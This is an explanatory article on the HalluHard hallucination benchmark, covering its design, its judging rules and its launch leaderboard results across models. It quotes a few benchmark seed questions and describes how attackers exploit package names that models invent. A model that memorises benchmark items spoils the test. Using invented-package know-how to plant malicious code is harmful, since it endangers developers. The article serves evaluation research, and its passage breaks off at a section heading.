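# HalluHard leaderboard results for leading AI models in early 2026

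## What is HalluHard and what was it built to measure?

When HalluHard launched in February 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 30.2%, with web search enabled. Without web search, the same model's rate was 60.0%.

A language model is a program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. It learns from a huge body of existing writing, and its answers are fluent whether or not they are well founded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of the first author's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A plausible falsehood of this kind is called a hallucination. Bad training text explains some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on flawless text would still make errors because of what the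 training process rewards.

HalluHard is a benchmark, a set of questions and a method of scoring the answers, used to compare models. Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad and Nicolas Flammarion built it at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, with Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. They released the code publicly with their paper, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). According to C4DT's catalogue entry, *HalluHard*, the project belongs to Martin Jaggi's machine learning laboratory at EPFL, and the code includes scripts for generating answers, judging them and reporting the results, so outsiders can test other models.

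The launch paper reports scores for 17 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three Chinese developers. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Several of the 17 are thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much reasoning they do. "With search" means the model could use its maker's built-in web search while answering.

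### What counts as a hallucination

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output with no support in either what the model learned in training or the documents in its context. People often use the word more broadly, for anything false that a chatbot writes. Under the narrower definition, an irrelevant page from a search tool is a retrieval failure, errors from stale or skewed training text are data problems, and writing 1 + 1 = 3 is a reasoning error. The researchers argue that these failures come from different abilities, so a test that lumps them together can't show which one needs fixing.

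HalluHard's definition of hallucination follows *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that separates hallucination from "factuality", or truth about the world. *HalluLens* uses the Olympics as an example. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and someone asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Games took place, it may answer Tokyo. That answer is wrong, because Paris has hosted since, but it isn't a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned in training. If someone instead gives a model a document that claims the latest Games took place in Cape Town, and asks where they were according to the document, the answer Paris is a hallucination even though it is true, because it contradicts the source.

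This works in theory but is hard to apply, because outsiders generally cannot look through a leading model's training text. Bang and colleagues instead build questions from Wikipedia, which they assume nearly every advanced model has trained on. Fan and colleagues don't think this works for long, open-ended answers, because a model may have learned a fact somewhere else, so a mismatch with a Wikipedia article proves little. They have the model name its sources, which they then read.

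HalluHard checks atomic claims, each of which is one checkable statement from the answer together with the source the model cites for it. An automated judge built on a language model looks up the source and decides whether the claim fails. A reference failure means the source does not exist or its details are wrong. A content failure means the source does not fully support what the model attributes to it. A claim with a reference failure also counts as a content failure, because nobody can check content against a source that isn't there. If the model answers that it does not know or cannot verify something, that counts as an abstention rather than a hallucination.

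Content failures are the worse kind for a user. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about something else. The case is real and the link would work, so a reader would have to open and read it to notice the error. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

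The working measure therefore differs slightly from the definition. A statement with the wrong citation fails even if it is true, or if the model learned it in training and it therefore has support under the definition. *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, The Decoder's launch coverage, says the best model produces "incorrect information" in nearly a third of cases, which is more than the test can show. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checked claims that the cited sources do not support, and some of those claims will be true.

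### Why build another one?

By early 2026, the older tests left models little room to improve. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that each have a single indisputable answer. Before HalluHard's launch, GPT-4o Search Preview, an OpenAI model with web access, had already reached 90% on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in thinking mode with search had reached 95.1%. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, so there were perhaps two points left to gain. On LongFact, which asks for long answers, the GPT-5 family's error rate was down to about 1% even without web browsing. Fan and colleagues attributed this to LongFact's topics, which the web covers thoroughly. TruthfulQA, another popular test, had more serious problems. Bang and colleagues found that it had leaked into training data and that some of its official answers were wrong.

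A second complaint is that most earlier tests ask single questions, while people mostly use chatbots in conversations, where references pile up and an early mistake can carry over into later answers. A few earlier tests had several turns, but some only asked the model to spot errors in dialogues that people had already labeled, and another compared the model's answers with a prepared key. These designs make checking easier but leave out the open-ended answers that people usually want.

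HalluHard also checks claims more thoroughly than the standard tool, LongFact's SAFE. SAFE splits an answer into claims, runs a handful of Google searches on each one and judges it from the snippets, the few lines under each link. It may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote deep inside a PDF, or accept a false one because a snippet is vague. In a particle physics example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a review article for a claim about how leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, affect a rare decay. SAFE retrieved only snippets describing a general review and marked the claim as unsupported. HalluHard's judge fetches full texts, including PDFs, and found that the review does discuss the effect.

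The case for a harder test seems solid, at least for models that can search. But C4DT describes HalluHard as designed to make hallucinations as difficult to avoid as possible, so 30.2% is not an estimate of the share of hallucinated claims in ordinary chats.

### The 950 questions

HalluHard has 950 prepared questions, called seed questions, that each open a test conversation. There are 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Fan and colleagues report that domain experts reviewed all the questions the team generated.

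Most of the law questions come from Magesh and colleagues, whose full question set had led commercial legal tools to hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time. Fan and colleagues kept four types that invite open answers:

- SCALR questions, which put to the model an issue that the US Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019.
- Rule QA, which asks for a well-established rule, such as the four factors of fair use.
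- Changes in Law, where a recent appeals court ruling has changed the right answer.
- Bar exam questions, without the multiple-choice options.

In one seed question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. The question is whether the court can admit testimony that, the night before the assault, he talked of going to visit his mother about 1,000 miles away.

A language model wrote another 50 law questions in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student validated them. That leaves 200 for the older set, but the June 2024 version of the study by Magesh and colleagues has only 80 questions of these four types. Fan and colleagues cite the 2025 journal version and do not explain where the other 120 came from. LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, is one possible source because two of the types derive from it.

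GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific preprints. Fan and colleagues chose papers from 2023 or earlier so that the tested models could have seen them in training. Half the papers are famous, with more than 1,000 citations, and half are niche, with between 5 and 30. One example is how survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen, deals with explanatory variables and censored observations (cases where the study ended before the event happened). The question names no paper, so a model can cite any source that supports its answer.

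GPT-5-mini also wrote the medical questions, in the style of a written exam. It based them on clinical guidelines published before 2023, such as those from NICE, the body that issues them in England. One question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, including how these drugs work, what they typically target, and how that informs their clinical use.

The coding questions, which cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir, are built differently. They follow the method of *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines a stock request with a programming task. One HalluHard question, for example, is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for machines in a cluster to share updates.

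A model may well recommend a library that does not exist. Krishna and colleagues imagine one that recommends a nonexistent password package called securehashlib. An attacker who notices the recommendation can register the name and fill the package with code that steals passwords. All 11 models in their study invented packages, on 0.22% to 46.15% of prompts depending on the model and the language.

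Answers to coding questions rarely include citations, so the judge checks the whole response for installation commands, imported packages and function calls that refer to things that don't exist. For instance, a call to `pandas.read_jsonl` would fail because the pandas library has no function of that name. The hallucination rate in coding is the share of responses that contain at least one of these errors.

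### A conversation in three turns

Each conversation has three turns, each consisting of a question and its answer. The first question is called the seed question. Fan and colleagues attach an instruction to include inline citations to all three questions. For law, the model must cite cases and statutes precisely, down to the page or passage, and end every sentence that relies on an authority with a citation. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they require word-for-word quotations from sources, but the law instruction requires only citations.

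After the tested model's first answer, a second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question, which the tested model answers with the whole conversation in context. The two models then repeat this step once. For legal questions, the second model is instructed to write one natural question that a practitioner or student might ask next, specific to the precedents or principles under discussion.

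HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, has a short example conversation. It opens with a question about what people mean when they say that language models hallucinate. The tested model answers that the output sounds confident but lacks reliable evidence, and cites a 2023 survey. The second model then asks for a straightforward benchmark to test this. The tested model recommends SimpleQA, cites the right 2024 paper, and adds that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge".

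That last detail is a content failure. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers do not change over time. The mistake is easy to miss because everything around it is correct. In the third turn, the second model's message criticizes SimpleQA as rather simplistic and includes a question about open-ended answers, and the tested model's reply suggests LongFact. The false description of SimpleQA is now part of the tested model's input. It causes no further errors here, but a longer discussion of SimpleQA could easily have built on it.

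Follow-up questions depend on a model's earlier answers, so two models that start from the same seed question can face different second and third questions. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it means that only the first turn is strictly the same for every model.

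## How is a conversation turned into a hallucination rate?

Fan and colleagues check a sample of the cited claims in each answer, calculate a failure rate for each subject and average the four rates. For coding, they use a different procedure that checks whole responses.

### Finding the claims

In law, research and medicine, a language model first lists the atomic claims in each answer. For each claim, it copies the passage, the name of the source and what the answer attributes to that source. It skips any source that the answer merely lists. It may use citations grouped at the end only if a footnote number or similar marker clearly ties them to a sentence. It also leaves out hedges and expressions of uncertainty.

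A statement without a citation is therefore left out of the calculation, even if it is false. Fan and colleagues ask the tested models to cite their sources throughout, which should keep such statements rare. Still, a model that left its least reliable statements uncited would get a lower hallucination rate than it should.

From each answer's list, the researchers draw five claims at random. If the list has fewer than five, they take them all.

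### Checking a claim

The judge for these three subjects runs on GPT-5-mini-thinking, the thinking version of the small OpenAI model that wrote the research and medical questions. It looks for the cited source through Serper, a commercial search service. For each claim, it can search up to five times, with five results per search, so it can try again if a search finds nothing useful.

The system then fetches the full pages behind the results, including PDFs. A court opinion or a clinical guideline can be very long, so the system selects about 1,500 words of evidence for the judge to read. A sound claim can still fail if the selection omits the supporting passage. As a fallback, the system can pass the claim to a model with built-in search.

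The judge then gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content, and a claim has to pass both.

In the SimpleQA example on HalluHard's website, the reference passes. It is *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The content fails because of the words "time-sensitive knowledge".

The rest of the claim is right. Wei and colleagues did aim to write challenging questions, and their topics run from science to TV shows. But a question about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, had to name the season, because a new season could change the answer. One invented detail is enough for the judge to mark the whole claim as a hallucination.

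The searching is fairly cheap. Fan and colleagues put the search calls at about $0.11 per ten answers judged, or roughly $10 for the 900 answers that each model gives in these three subjects. This excludes the fees for GPT-5-mini-thinking. With those fees included, the judge costs about a third as much as an OpenAI model that does its own searching, and takes about as long.

### The rules behind the verdicts

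Fan and colleagues give the judge strict instructions. The table shows how the main situations count under the version for law; the versions for research and medicine are similar.

| What the judge finds | Reference | Content | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source matches the citation and fully supports the claim | Pass | Pass | No |
| The source matches the citation but supports only part of the claim | Pass | Fail | Yes |
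| Any detail of the citation is wrong | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| The citation is too vague to identify one source | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| The model says that it does not know or cannot verify something | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| The judge cannot open the pages it needs | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

For a court case, the details that must match include the parties' names, the law report's volume and page, the court and the year, if the answer gives them. The judge must not silently correct typos. In one research answer, a tested model cited a physics article as running from page 637 to 644. The judge found that the article ends on page 645 and failed the reference, although a human annotator had accepted it.

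A failed reference also counts as a content failure, so the claim fails both checks even if the physics article contains exactly what the answer attributes to it. Adding the two failure rates would therefore count some claims twice.

A claim also fails if the cited source supports only part of it. One answer gave advice on helping students who struggle with physics and cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The judge found that the book supported the general ideas that struggle is part of learning and that teachers should encourage effort and persistence. It did not find the sample questions that the answer suggested teachers ask, such as whether the student can draw a diagram. The claim therefore failed, even though the questions are a plausible application of Dweck's ideas.

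These rules produce a higher rate than a lenient reader would. A failed claim can be anything from an invented court case to a page number that is off by one, and all failed claims count equally.

Two other rules can lower the rate instead. Abstentions don't count as hallucinations, so a model can improve its rate by admitting that it can't verify something. A claim also doesn't count if the judge can't open the pages it needs, for example because a site blocks access or returns a "page not found" error. An invented web address can produce the same error, so this rule might excuse some made-up links. An invented title should still count as a hallucination, since no search will find a matching source.

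### How coding differs

For coding, the judge is GPT-5-mini with web search, and it reads the whole response at once. Checking each function call separately would produce false alarms, because programmers often define their own functions, and a web search for one of these would find nothing even if the code is fine.

The judge checks for errors in imports, installation instructions and the use of functions. Calling a nonexistent function fails the response, as does using a nonexistent parameter or incorrectly describing a function's behavior.

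The judge stops looking for more errors of a given kind once it has found one, since one is enough. A long program with one wrong parameter therefore counts the same as a program built on several nonexistent packages. Ordinary bugs, such as a loop that ends too early, don't count.

### From verdicts to one score

In law, research and medicine, the formula is:

Hallucination rate = (claims that fail ÷ claims checked) × 100%

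In coding, it is:

Hallucination rate = (responses with at least one error ÷ all responses) × 100%

To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 seed questions in each of the first three subjects. With three turns per conversation and five claims per answer, that makes at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per subject. The actual number is usually a little lower because some answers contain fewer than five claims. In law without search, Claude Opus 4.5 supplied 1,454 claims and GPT-5.2 without thinking supplied 1,267. In coding, the researchers used all 200 questions, which gives 200 × 3 = 600 responses. The published rates are therefore based on 500 of the benchmark's 950 questions.

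Fan and colleagues also argue that sampling the same number of claims from each answer keeps models comparable without a separate measure of how much of the relevant information an answer covers. Tests of this kind often include that measure because a model can get a low error rate by writing very little. The argument seems only partly right. Fixed sampling stops long answers from outweighing short ones, but a model that makes a few safe claims per answer will still get a lower rate than one that attempts more.

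The overall score is the plain mean of the four subject rates. With search, Opus 4.5 had rates of 33.0% in law, 29.6% in research, 29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in coding:

(33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0) ÷ 4 = 30.2

Each subject has the same weight in the mean, although coding contributes 600 responses and the others up to 1,500 claims each. The mean also mixes two units, since the coding rate is a share of responses and the other three are shares of claims. Leaving out coding would only raise the score for Opus 4.5 with search to 30.6%, because its four rates are so close. Without search, it would raise the model's score from 60.0% to 71.5%, because the rate is 25.7% in coding, 44.8% in law and about 85% in both research and medicine.

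### What a rate of 30% means

For Opus 4.5 with search, the judge rejected about three in ten of the cited claims it checked in law, research and medicine. In coding, about three in ten responses contained at least one error.

The Decoder reports that the model hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases", which a reader could easily take to mean answers or whole conversations. Reading "cases" as answers would be right for coding. In the other subjects, the share of answers containing a hallucination is almost certainly higher than 30 percent, because an answer usually contains several claims and only one has to fail.

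Suppose that every answer contains five claims, and that each claim fails 30% of the time regardless of the others. The chance that all five pass is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about 83% of answers contain at least one failure. For a conversation with 15 claims, the chance of at least one failure is about 99.5%.

Real failures are not independent, so these figures are too high. At one extreme, if 30% of the answers were wrong on all five claims and the rest were perfect, the claim rate would still be 30%, and only 30% of answers would contain a failure. At the other extreme, if half the answers contained one failure and half contained two, the claim rate would again be 30%, but every answer would contain a failure.

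Failures are likely to cluster somewhat. A question on an obscure topic is likely to produce several at once, while an easy one may produce none. Several claims may also rest on the same wrong citation and so fail together. According to HalluHard's website, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

A mistake can also lead to new ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When the researchers presented those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The later errors therefore often resulted from the first wrong answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

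Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how strong this effect is in small versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. Depending on the version, a claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. Some of that increase reflects difficult topics. To control for difficulty, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the ratio fell to between 1.08 and 1.71.

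This much clustering changes the five-claim example only moderately. If the overall failure rate stays at 30% but a claim is 1.71 times as likely to fail after a failed claim as after a correct one, about 78% of answers contain at least one failure, down from 83%. With a factor of 2.85, the share is about 70%. These figures are only a rough guide to HalluHard, which tests much larger models and draws claims from anywhere in an answer, so the claims may not be consecutive.

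Clustering also makes the claim rate less certain than it would be with 1,500 independent checks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that when test scores come in groups, accounting for the groups can triple the margin of error.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides some direct evidence because it reports both kinds of rate. The study tested eight systems that look up passages of law and then have a language model write an answer from those passages. It counted a claim as failed if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

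One of the weaker systems used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer questions about a national civil code. Its answers contained about six claims each, and on average 17.9% of its claims failed. If the failures had been independent, roughly 70% of its answers would have contained at least one failed claim. The actual share was 45.8%, so the failures tended to cluster in the same answers. Of the 77 flawed answers, 33 had one failed claim and 44 had two or more.

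A system built on GPT-5 did much better on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims failed, but its answers had about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one failed claim. If claims had failed independently, about 24% of the answers would have contained one, so the failures clustered only a little.

A claim rate therefore can't be converted into a share of flawed answers by a fixed formula. But Opus 4.5 with search fails on a larger share of its claims in law, research and medicine than any of the eight systems that Das and colleagues tested, although the two studies judge claims slightly differently. So more than half of its answers in those subjects probably contain at least one failed claim.

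## How did the flagship models rank at launch?

The launch table has 17 rows covering 12 models. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 appear both with and without thinking, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 thinking each have an extra row with search. All 12 models came out between August and December 2025.

These are the hallucination rates, in percent, that Fan and colleagues measured, ordered from the lowest average to the highest. The two rows with search are in bold. DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner are the non-thinking and thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2.

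| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5, with search** | **30.2** | **33.0** | **29.6** | **29.2** | **29.0** |
| **GPT-5.2 thinking, with search** | **38.2** | **35.6** | **52.6** | **48.8** | **15.8** |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
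| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 64.8 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 52.0 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75.8 | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 63.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
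| GLM-4.7 thinking | 77.1 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 80.1 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |

### With search and without

The ranking with search has only two entries. Opus 4.5 comes first with a hallucination rate of 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 thinking comes second with 38.2%. Opus 4.5 had the lower rate in law, research and medicine. GPT-5.2 thinking had the lower rate in coding, where its 15.8% is the lowest in the table. Without coding, the gap between the two would be about 15 percentage points instead of 8.

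This gap is easy to miss in the paper's introduction, where Fan and colleagues give a hallucination rate of roughly 30% for both models with search. The HalluHard website repeats that figure in its list of takeaways, but only Opus 4.5 had a rate that low. The paper's abstract gives 30% for Opus 4.5 alone, and The Decoder correctly reported 38.2% for GPT-5.2 thinking, so the shared figure looks like loose wording rather than a second set of results.

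Without search, OpenAI's models had the two lowest hallucination rates, 53.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without thinking. Opus 4.5 followed at 60.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 61.9%. Search lowered the rate of Opus 4.5 by about twice as many points as that of GPT-5.2 thinking, so which company's flagship hallucinated least depends on whether the models could search.

Among models without search, none had the lowest hallucination rate in every subject. GPT-5.2 thinking had the lowest rates in law and research, GPT-5.2 without thinking had the lowest in medicine, and Opus 4.5 had the lowest in coding, at 25.7%. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, calls it the best model in the world for coding, but the HalluHard result supports this only for hallucination rates among models without search.

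Coding is also the main reason Opus 4.5 comes so close to GPT-5.2 without thinking. Opus's coding rate is 11 points lower, while its rate in medicine is 13 points higher. On the other three subjects alone, the gap between the two models' averages would grow from 1.2 points to 5.3.

### What the default settings were

Fan and colleagues ran each model at what they list as its default reasoning effort. They list "medium" for GPT-5.2 thinking, but OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, gives the default as "none". A developer who leaves the setting alone gets the model in the 58.8% row, and has to turn thinking on to get the one in the 53.8% row. If each company's flagship had run on its actual default settings, OpenAI's lead over Opus 4.5 without search would have been 1.2 points instead of 6.2.

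The settings for the Claude models are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues list "high" as the default effort for all three. *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, confirms this for Opus 4.5 but does not include Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 among the models that have the setting. Effort is also separate from thinking, so a developer can run Opus 4.5 at high effort with thinking on or off, and the HalluHard paper's list of settings gives only the effort. If thinking was off, the fairer comparison for Opus 4.5 is with GPT-5.2 without thinking, which scored almost the same.

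Another setting, temperature, controls how random a model's choice of words is. Fan and colleagues set it to zero for most models but left the GPT and Gemini models at their defaults. This difference probably had little effect on the ranking. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the average rate fell from 60.0% to 59.6% for Opus 4.5 and rose from 77.1% to 77.5% for GLM-4.7.

### Which configurations are missing

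The leaderboard has no results for Google's models with search. Fan and colleagues explain that Gemini's search runs through a service called Vertex AI Search, which returned links the judge could not open. Claims that cite such links don't count, so a Gemini score would probably have been based on very few claims.

The Chinese models have no search rows because their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to access them, did not offer built-in search. A developer can connect a separate search tool to an open-weight model, but the result would depend partly on the tool.

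The table also has no results with search for the smaller Claude models or for any GPT model besides GPT-5.2 thinking, so Sonnet 4.5 with search might have done better than GPT-5.2 thinking with search. GPT-5.2 thinking ranked second of only two models with search, so its 38.2% is more useful than its rank.

The table covers a wider range of models without search, but it still omits GPT-5.2 pro, OpenAI's version for difficult problems that may take longer to solve, and all models from xAI, Meta and Mistral.

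### Larger and newer models did better

Within each family, the average rate falls as the models get larger or more capable:

- For the GPT-5 models without thinking, it falls from 85.1% for nano to 75.9% for mini and 71.8% for the standard version.
- For Claude 4.5, it falls from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus.
- For Gemini 3, it falls from 69.5% for Flash to 61.9% for Pro.

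Differences in reasoning effort can't explain the pattern in the GPT-5 family. Fan and colleagues ran nano and mini at "minimal" effort and the standard version at "none", so the largest model did best with the least reasoning.

In medicine, the standard model's hallucination rate (92.8%) was no lower than mini's (92.7%), so HalluHard slightly overstates the pattern when it describes the reduction from nano to mini to standard as consistent in all subjects. Most of the gain from nano to standard came from law, where the rate fell by 24.5 points, and coding, where it fell by 20.7. It fell by only 5.8 points in research and 2.5 in medicine. The Claude family's gains were also much larger in law and coding than in the other two subjects.

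OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four months after GPT-5. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 58.8%, down from 71.8% for GPT-5. The rate fell in every subject, with the largest drop, 20 points, in medicine. GPT-5.2 without thinking also did better than GPT-5 with thinking, which had a rate of 64.8%.

More recent training text is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5.2's lower rate. Its training text runs to August 2025 and GPT-5's to September 2024, but the research and medical questions come from documents that predate both. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as generally more concise than GPT-5 and more inclined to favor correctness, which would fit the lower rate, but doesn't explain how it achieved this.

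Hallucination rates in the GPT-5 family drop from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking. The Decoder uses these figures to illustrate that bigger models hallucinate less, but only the first drop is an effect of size. Of the 18 points in the second drop, 13 come from the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and 5 from thinking.

### Where the Chinese models placed

The four open-weight entries all ranked in the bottom seven. DeepSeek Chat had the lowest hallucination rate of the four at 75.8%, almost the same as GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek Reasoner had a rate of 76.8%, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 had 77.1%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 80.1%, slightly worse than Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model.

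The gap between DeepSeek and the leading models varies by subject. In law, both DeepSeek modes are within 4 points of GPT-5 without thinking. In coding, both are far behind, and DeepSeek Reasoner has the highest coding hallucination rate in the table at 74.6%, worse even than GPT-5-nano.

The Decoder notes that Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 usually keep up with the top models on other benchmarks, and suspects that their developers optimized them for benchmark scores rather than reliability. That may be right, but HalluHard provides no evidence for it. The models could be good at reasoning but have less knowledge of obscure facts, or be less likely to decline questions they can't answer. Either would raise the hallucination rate even if nobody had trained them for a particular test.

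### What thinking changed

Three models ran both with and without thinking. The next table shows how many points the rate changed with thinking on, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −7.0 | −5.9 | −3.8 | −9.0 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.0 | −12.9 | −4.1 | +1.3 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

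Thinking lowered the average from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's average rose from 75.8% to 76.8%, which Fan and colleagues don't consider a meaningful difference. The whole increase came from coding, while DeepSeek's rates in law, research and medicine fell very slightly.

Fan and colleagues point out that thinking reduced GPT-5's coding errors in every language except Python, where the rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7%. Thinking also raised the Python error rates of the other two models, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek. One possible reason is that thinking models write longer programs, which have more places for an error. But length can't be the only factor, because thinking lowered the rates of both GPT models in Scala, R and Elixir.

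Thinking helped the GPT models but not DeepSeek. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking helps a model detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer, so that it abstains instead of guessing. They base this hypothesis on a separate experiment with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with thinking than without it, while DeepSeek tended to abstain less often.

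The idea is plausible, but it is uncertain how far it applies to the main test, where answers are long and models abstain much less. In law, GPT-5.2 supplied more cited claims with thinking (1,472) than without (1,267), so its lower rate there did not come from citing less.

Fan and colleagues also see a persistent gap in reasoning between proprietary and open-weight models. There is little evidence on the effect of thinking itself, because DeepSeek is the only open-weight model they ran both with and without thinking. They ran Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 only with thinking, so those models' scores don't show whether it helped.

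### Does more reasoning effort help?

Fan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 at different effort settings, but only in law and without search. The counts of failed claims in the table below are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the hallucination rate by the number of claims checked.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate (%) | Claims checked | Failed claims | Different sources cited |
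|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4 | 1,267 | 588 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8 | 1,449 | 417 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5 | 1,472 | 493 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7 | 1,477 | 380 | 920 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2 | 1,184 | 547 | 734 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7 | 1,389 | 621 | 895 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8 | 1,454 | 651 | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell by almost 18 percentage points when the thinking setting went from none to low, then rose at medium and fell again at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

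The rise at medium may well be chance. When Fan and colleagues varied GLM-4.7's temperature, its hallucination rate in law ranged from 64.6% to 69.4% with no consistent trend. That range is as large as the 4.7-point difference between low and medium here.

According to HalluHard, more reasoning effort doesn't reliably help because models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims and so more opportunities to hallucinate. Part of this is clearly true, since both models made more claims and cited more sources at higher effort. From low to high effort, the number of different sources in Opus 4.5's checked claims rose by 46%.

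But the hallucination rate is a share of claims, so writing more claims raises it only if the extra ones are less reliable than the rest. That could happen if the model had already used up the cases it knew well.

The results give little support for that explanation. GPT-5.2 made the most claims at high effort, where its failure rate was lowest, and the fewest with no thinking, where its rate was highest. The claims and the rate rose together only from low to medium effort, and the number of claims grew by less than 2%. Opus 4.5 made 270 more claims at high effort than at low, with about 104 more failures. If the extra claims are treated as additions to the low-effort answers, about 39% of them would have failed, slightly below the low-effort rate.

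The explanation accounts for the number of errors better than for the error rate. Opus 4.5's answers contain more unsupported claims at high effort than at low effort because they contain more claims of every kind. The increase could be considerably larger than the table suggests, because at most five claims per answer are checked. Both models are close to that limit at high effort, so an answer with six claims and one with twenty are counted the same.

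The two companies also mean different things by effort. OpenAI's setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and developers adjust the length of the answer with a separate setting. Anthropic's setting affects everything the model writes, including the visible answer, even when thinking is off. This may be why the number of claims rose by 23% from low to high effort for Opus 4.5 and by only 2% for GPT-5.2.

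The flat results for Opus 4.5 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of thinking, since they may mainly compare shorter answers with longer ones. More effort did improve the same model's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at the highest effort.

Testing GPT-5.2 at medium effort may have made its place in the launch table look slightly worse than it could have been. If the high-effort result in law were used and the other subjects stayed the same, its average without search would fall from 53.8% to 51.8%. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, also lists an "xhigh" level above high, which Fan and colleagues did not include in their test of effort.

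## Why did rates differ between law, research, medicine and coding?

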